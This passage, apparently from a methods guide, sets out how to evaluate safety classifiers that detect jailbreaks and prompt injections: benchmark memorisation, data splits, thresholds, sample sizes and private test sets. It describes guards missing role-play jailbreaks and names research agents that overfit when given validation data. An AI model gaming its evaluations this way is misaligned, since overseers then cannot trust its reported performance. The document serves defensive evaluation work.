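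Other new test sets raise the same problem. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most existing guards scored poorly on its new benchmark, RobloxGuard Eval, and that some had an F1 below 30%, including guards that did well on public benchmarks. The public benchmarks may have become too easy, as the paper suggests, but a company's own benchmark may also apply different rules about what is unsafe. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and scored their finished guard on them once. The guard wrongly flagged 56% of the safe responses, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets they had used during development. The safe responses in the new set were continuations of role-play jailbreaks, and this narrow focus probably explains part of the difference.

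### Memory or scope

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report the most extreme contrast. ProtectAI's second detector, which has 184 million parameters, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for their project and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 plain requests. They warn that the language model may have reproduced publicly known attacks in the 50 prompts, and conclude that the detector had memorised such attacks.

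The two sets also test different abilities. The first contains prompt injections and jailbreaks, and ProtectAI trained the detector to find prompt injections. A plain request for something harmful contains no injected command, so a detector that only looks for such commands should not flag it. In Fomin's own tests, the same detector flagged 0.0% of plain harmful requests, 73.6% of jailbreaks, 100% of attempts to extract a password and 4.2% of benign prompts. Its narrow scope would be enough to produce a score of zero on JailbreakBench, even if it had memorised nothing.

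Neves and colleagues list the detector's F1 of zero as the highest over all thresholds, but it must come from a fixed threshold, because flagging all 200 prompts would give 0.667. The detector's AUROC was 0.600, above chance but below the 0.654 from ranking the same prompts by length.

Limited scope doesn't rule out memorization as an explanation for the perfect score on the first set. To test for memorization, an evaluator would have to write new prompt injections of the same kinds and compare the scores. GuardNet, Neves and colleagues' detector, also did worse on JailbreakBench, with an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.92 on the 50 prompts. The choice of threshold may explain part of that drop, but GuardNet's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell from 0.947 to 0.747. Here too, the change of task could explain the lower scores.

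### Rewriting each public prompt

An evaluator can remove much of the difference in difficulty by rewriting the public prompts. Each rewrite should keep the request, its label, its approximate length and how openly it states its aim, and change only the wording. The writer should not know the guard's verdicts. The evaluator then runs the guard on both versions and compares the verdicts pair by pair.

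For example, in 100 pairs of harmful prompts, a guard might flag only the public version in 12 pairs and only the rewrite in 3, so its detection rate would be 9 percentage points higher on the public prompts. If each of the 15 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

The rewrites may still be slightly harder than the originals. To check, the evaluator can run a second guard whose developer did not train on the benchmark and subtract its drop:

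estimated effect of memorised wording = (public − rewrite, first guard) − (public − rewrite, second guard)

If the second guard's detection rate is 5 points higher on the public versions, the estimate for the first guard is 4 points. With only 100 pairs, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The subtraction also assumes that the rewording would affect both guards equally if neither had seen the benchmark.

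This test measures whether a guard has memorised the wording of a request, and may miss memorisation of the request itself. A guard trained on the public version may also recognise the rewrite, as the probes fitted by Zhang and colleagues recognised requests after a change of characters. A large difference that does not appear in the second guard is good evidence of overlap, but a small difference does not show that the guard was not trained on the benchmark. To detect memorised requests, the evaluator needs new requests of the same type and difficulty, which are harder to match to the originals than rewrites are.

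The tests by Oblakov and colleagues include a natural comparison of this kind because their Russian and English prompt-injection sets are translations of the same 4,417 prompts.

| Guard | Russian version detected | English version detected |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 99.9% | 88% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 89.4% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.3% | 71% |

At least 27.1% of the Russian prompts matched HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data, but only 0.07% of the English ones did. The guard scores 12 points higher in Russian than in English, but this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from memorised prompts, because guards differ too much in how well they handle each language. On the same prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B scores 16 points higher in Russian, while Llama Guard 3 scores higher in English. Overlap may also have raised HiveTraceGuard-Pro's English score, since training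 on a prompt in Russian could help a bilingual guard recognise its translation.

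## A procedure for tuning and reporting on different prompts

An evaluator can avoid leaking test requests into tuning by setting aside the requests that will produce the published figure before any tuning, and scoring them only once. The evaluator then splits the remaining requests into a development set, for reading errors and choosing the instruction, layer or model, and a threshold-setting set, for setting the threshold once those choices are final. The threshold needs its own set because tuning has already improved the scores on the development set. If benign development requests score lower than new benign requests will, a threshold that flags 10% of the development requests will flag more than 10% of the new ones.

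### The nine steps

1. State the claim: which classifier, what kind of requests, and which rates.
2. Choose the holdout that matches the claim, such as new requests, new types of rewrite or new datasets.
3. Group all forms and near copies of a request into one item.
4. Assign whole items at random to the development, threshold-setting and report sets.
5. Write down the threshold rule, the exclusions and the treatment of missing verdicts.
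6. Tune on the development set, then apply the threshold rule to the threshold-setting set.
7. Freeze the model version, instruction, threshold and scoring code.
8. Score the report set once.
9. Publish the result and every earlier look at the report set.

In the running example, the evaluator has 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in matched pairs, each in plain text and four rewrites. The classifier is an instructed judge, and its score is the probability that it answers "unsafe". The evaluator needs an item-level holdout to test the claim that the judge detects most new harmful requests in these five forms while flagging about 10% of new benign requests in plain text.

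| Set | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 30 | 30 | Choose among 20 instructions |
| Threshold-setting | 0 | 30 | Place the threshold |
| Report | 70 | 40 | Compute the published rates |

The threshold rule uses only benign scores, so the harmful partners of the 30 threshold-setting requests can go into the report set. This splits some matched pairs between the two sets, but a single threshold taken from 30 scores carries very little information about any particular harmful request. The rule flags 3 of the 30 benign requests by placing the threshold just below the third-highest score. On average, it will flag 3/31, or 9.7%, of new benign requests, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

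Suppose the frozen judge then flags 294 of the 350 harmful prompts in the report set, or 84%. If verdicts on two forms of a request have a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval is about 77% to 91%. If the judge also flags 5 of the 40 plain benign requests, the false-positive rate is 12.5%, with an interval of about 5% to 26%. The evaluator can claim a detection rate above 75%, but 40 benign requests are too few to show whether the judge meets the 10% false-positive target.

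The treatment of missing verdicts in step 5 can determine the result. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares its system for screening genetic sequences with general-purpose models on the same 844 records. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 399 of the 482 toxin sequences and flagged 2 of the other 83. Its detection rate is 83% if refusals count as flags, 2% if they are excluded, and 0.4% if they count as passes. Counting refusals as flags also produces a false-positive rate of 38% on the harmless sequences, although the model flagged none of those it assessed. The paper reports refusals in a separate column, so readers can apply whichever rule suits their use.

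Freezing has to include the language model that a probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model with an updated version. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so a check on AUROC alone would have missed the problem. A published rate therefore applies to one model version. Setting the threshold again on stored benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase, so it is worth keeping the prompts used to set the threshold after publication.

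### How large the report set has to be

As with Learn then Test, showing a detection rate above 95% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmful items, and with only 59 the classifier has to flag all of them. A good classifier will often miss at least one and fail the test.

| Misses allowed | Items needed to support 95% | Chance that a classifier with a true rate of 97% passes | Chance at a true rate of 99% |
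|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |

The evaluator has to choose a row of the table before scoring, because adding items after a miss until the result fits a later row would give a poor classifier extra chances to pass. A claim of 99% needs at least 299 items without a miss.

These numbers are counts of distinct requests, so adding rewritten versions of the same request doesn't help to reach them. Twelve requests in five forms each make 60 prompts, but if all five forms of a request always get the same verdict, 60 detections out of 60 only support a claim that the detection rate is at least 78%.

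False-positive rates are often close to zero, where the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works badly. For 2 false positives in 200 benign items, it runs from −0.4% to 2.4%. The Wilson interval avoids negative values:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.01, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the result is about 0.3% to 3.6%. For a service that gets 10,000 benign requests a day, that means about 30 to 360 wrongly flagged requests a day.

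Small holdouts can also make an improvement look more certain than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software agents that revise another agent's instructions using a suite of test cases. A controlling program splits the suite once, hides the held-out cases from the agents, and extracts only the overall held-out pass rate after each round. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. According to the paper, gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, but 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases out of 19, which could easily happen by chance. The paper draws more cautious conclusions from its other holdouts, which have four to eight cases, and skips the holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

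### A single split or cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets the evaluator report results on every item. The evaluator divides the 100 pairs into halves A and B, tunes on A and scores on B, then tunes on B and scores on A. The reported result is the average of the two scores. Each request is classified by a configuration that was tuned without it. Scoring all 100 harmful requests instead of 50 lowers the standard error by roughly 30%.

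The average describes the tuning procedure rather than any single configuration, because the two halves may select different ones. Suppose half A selects an instruction that detects 86% of the harmful requests in B, and half B selects another that detects 78% of those in A. The cross-fitted rate is 82%. If an evaluator then deploys the first instruction because it scored higher, they have used the reported data to choose it, so 86% is probably too high an estimate. Tuning again on all 100 pairs may produce a third instruction, which has no held-out score. The cross-fitted rate is a reasonable estimate for that instruction, though perhaps slightly low, because it was tuned on twice as much data.

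Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define this quantity for automatic searches over instructions. It is the score that the configuration chosen by a search with budget B would get on new items, averaged over repetitions of the whole search on new development data. Their own method, SIREN, estimates a narrower quantity, since it starts from the fixed shortlist left by a finished search. SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, uses one part to weight the candidates by score, and computes the weighted average of their scores on the other part. It then averages the results over the splits. Its confidence interval accounts for each item's effect on both the final score and the weights.

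How to read SIREN's figure depends heavily on the weighting. In the main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two instructions that score 90% and 70% would get weights of 55% and 45%, for a weighted average of about 81%. A company that always deploys the better instruction would want the 90% figure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted rule may estimate something other than the performance of the configuration the search returns. Weights that favor the top scorer more strongly come closer to picking the winner, but the paper's proof requires weights that change smoothly with the scores.

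A single split works for a company that has one finished classifier. Cross-fitting is better for comparing tuning methods, or when the set of prompts is so small that half of it would give a confidence interval too wide to be useful.

### After the first look

If the evaluator reads the 56 missed prompts in the example, finds that most are role-play, and rewrites the instruction, the whole report set becomes development data. Moving only the requests with misses would remove the difficult ones from the 70 harmful requests, and even the old instruction would score 100% on the rest.

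The evaluator then needs replacement requests, written to the same specification and with the same types of rewrite. Someone who has not seen the misses should write them, because a writer who has seen them might focus on role-play and make the new set harder than the old one. Running both the old and new instructions on the replacements shows whether a change in the score comes from the instruction or the requests. The report should still include the first result, identified as an earlier look.

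Some benchmarks replace items on a schedule. Young cites LiveBench, a test of general language models that takes new questions from recent sources every month. This is expensive for safety classifiers because people have to write and label the requests, so evaluators have reason to get more than one answer from each report set.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult the same holdout many times. The analyst can see the development set but never the holdout. For a detection rate, it works as follows:

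1. The analyst submits a configuration, and the algorithm computes its detection rate on the development set and on the holdout.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a tolerance, such as 4 points plus random noise, the algorithm returns the development rate.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

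If a configuration scores 90% on the development set and 88% on the holdout, the analyst gets back 90%. If the holdout score is 80% instead, the analyst might get back 80.7%. In both cases the analyst learns very little about individual holdout items, and so has little information to tune on.

Their experiment shows how badly an ordinary holdout can fail. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both the training half and the holdout, then built a classifier from the best 500. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves, but was 50% accurate on new data. When Thresholdout controlled the holdout, the same analyst got an estimate that was valid to within the 4-point tolerance.

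The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, gives a limit of roughly the square of that size for the number that reveal overfitting. The constants are a bigger obstacle for safety tests. For 20 questions, with a budget of one that reveals overfitting, the theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.1 million holdout items to keep all the answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. They did not intend the values in their proof for direct use and chose less strict ones for their experiment, but its holdout still had 10,000 items.

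A simpler restriction works better on small sets. If the evaluator learns only yes or no each time, for example whether the detection rate is above 90%, 20 questions can lead to at most about a million configurations, even when each choice depends on earlier answers. Covering all of them with the same 10-point margin and 95% confidence takes about 880 independent items under standard bounds. Twenty configurations fixed in advance would need about 335. The 70 harmful requests in the example are too few for any of these guarantees, so a small report set should be used only once.

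*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested yes-or-no feedback on Claude-based research agents that built and improved machine-learning models. The agents learned only whether each submission beat the best one so far. On classification tasks, this restriction gave valid confidence bounds on the final models' accuracy. The researchers could make the same agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data.

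### Test sets that outsiders cannot see

Keeping the report set private prevents developers from training on it if the evaluator runs the classifier on their own machines. A vendor can see any prompts sent to its service. The usual objection to a private set is that nobody else can check whether its labels are correct, whether its requests are representative, or whether the owner chose them to favour one product.

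Published hashes can show that held-out prompts have not changed since a given date. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses them for predictions about science, but the method would work for prompts too. The owner adds a random 16-byte salt to each entry, computes the SHA-256 hash of the result, and registers the hashes with a public timestamp. The salt stops outsiders from finding an entry by hashing likely guesses. When the owner later reveals an entry and its salt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. According to the paper, sealing proves that a list existed at a certain date but not that it is right. An evaluator could also seal several test sets and reveal only the most flattering one. The paper addresses this by keeping withdrawn lists on record and declaring each withdrawal.

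Under delayed release, the owner publishes the items in the report set after a fixed period so that outsiders can check the labels. The owner needs a new report set by then. Until the items are published, readers have to take the score on trust, and they may buy the product before they can check it.

An outside custodian can hold the items, run the frozen classifier and count how often the items are consulted. This addresses the owner's conflict of interest but requires trust in the custodian. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method that requires less trust. The owner commits to the items, and independent servers record when the commitment arrived. An unpredictable public source of random numbers then determines which items the owner must reveal. The servers sign the selection without seeing the items that stay hidden. If 5% of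 the labels in a large set are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them. A sample chosen by the owner offers no such assurance. However, each check uses up the revealed items, because developers can train on them afterwards.

### What to report

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and listed what a report should contain. For splits and holdouts, evaluators should explain how they separated pilot, tuning, evaluation and holdout data, and how the splits cover different task types, difficulties and sources. They should also state what rules governed changes after the split, and how the holdout will be protected, refreshed and accessed later. Other entries cover contamination checks, multiple comparisons and plans made before the run. Across the 635 benchmarks in their database, the median benchmark's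 documentation had only 10.7% of the fields they could check.

*Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' safety classifiers with four others on the same 72,229 "held-out items" from 21 public benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are translations of a single set into several languages, so the number of distinct requests must be much smaller. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier that Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records. Most came from Sangfor's own security team, but some were samples from public safety benchmarks, so any report of this classifier's score on a public benchmark should include a search for overlap between the benchmark and the training records.

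Even detailed reports can be inconsistent about which data were used to choose the threshold. Goehausen and Sousa say in one place that they chose Gate's overall threshold on the held-out predictions, and in another that they chose it on separate validation data. With 12,111 prompts, the difference is probably small. They disclose a more serious problem in their comparisons with competitors, where they set Gate's threshold on the same rows they then scored. They warn that this slightly overstates Gate's F1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes setting the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This guarantees no misses on those examples, so a 100% detection rate on them is no evidence about how well the classifier detects new ones.

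Results at one threshold show only part of a classifier's behaviour. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), an existing guard detected 24% of 105 harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 62% at a rate of 5%. The paper reports six such settings and removes overlapping prompts from its external test sets before scoring them.

The table below fills in a report for the running example and sets published practice beside it.

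| What to report | Running example | Published practice |
|---|---|---|
| Item and prompt counts | 70 harmful items in 350 prompts; 40 benign items in 40 prompts | *Exstill* counts translations of a request separately |
| Grouping rule | All forms of a request together; near copies matched on the plain text | Goehausen and Sousa use a split by row for the main result and a grouped split as a check |
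| Who tuned what, on which set | The evaluator chose among 20 instructions on 30 pairs | Górski and colleagues chose their best model on the prompts used for their main results |
| Threshold source | Just below the third-highest of 30 separate benign scores | Goehausen and Sousa give two different accounts |
| Overlap search | Not possible if the developer's training data is closed | Oblakov and colleagues searched for exact and near copies |
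| Interval method | Clustered by request for detection; Wilson for false positives | *BioFirewall* resamples 444 clusters of similar sequences instead of 844 records |
| Number of looks | One | Shire and Kim list all 137 entries in their register of planned analyses, including failed predictions |
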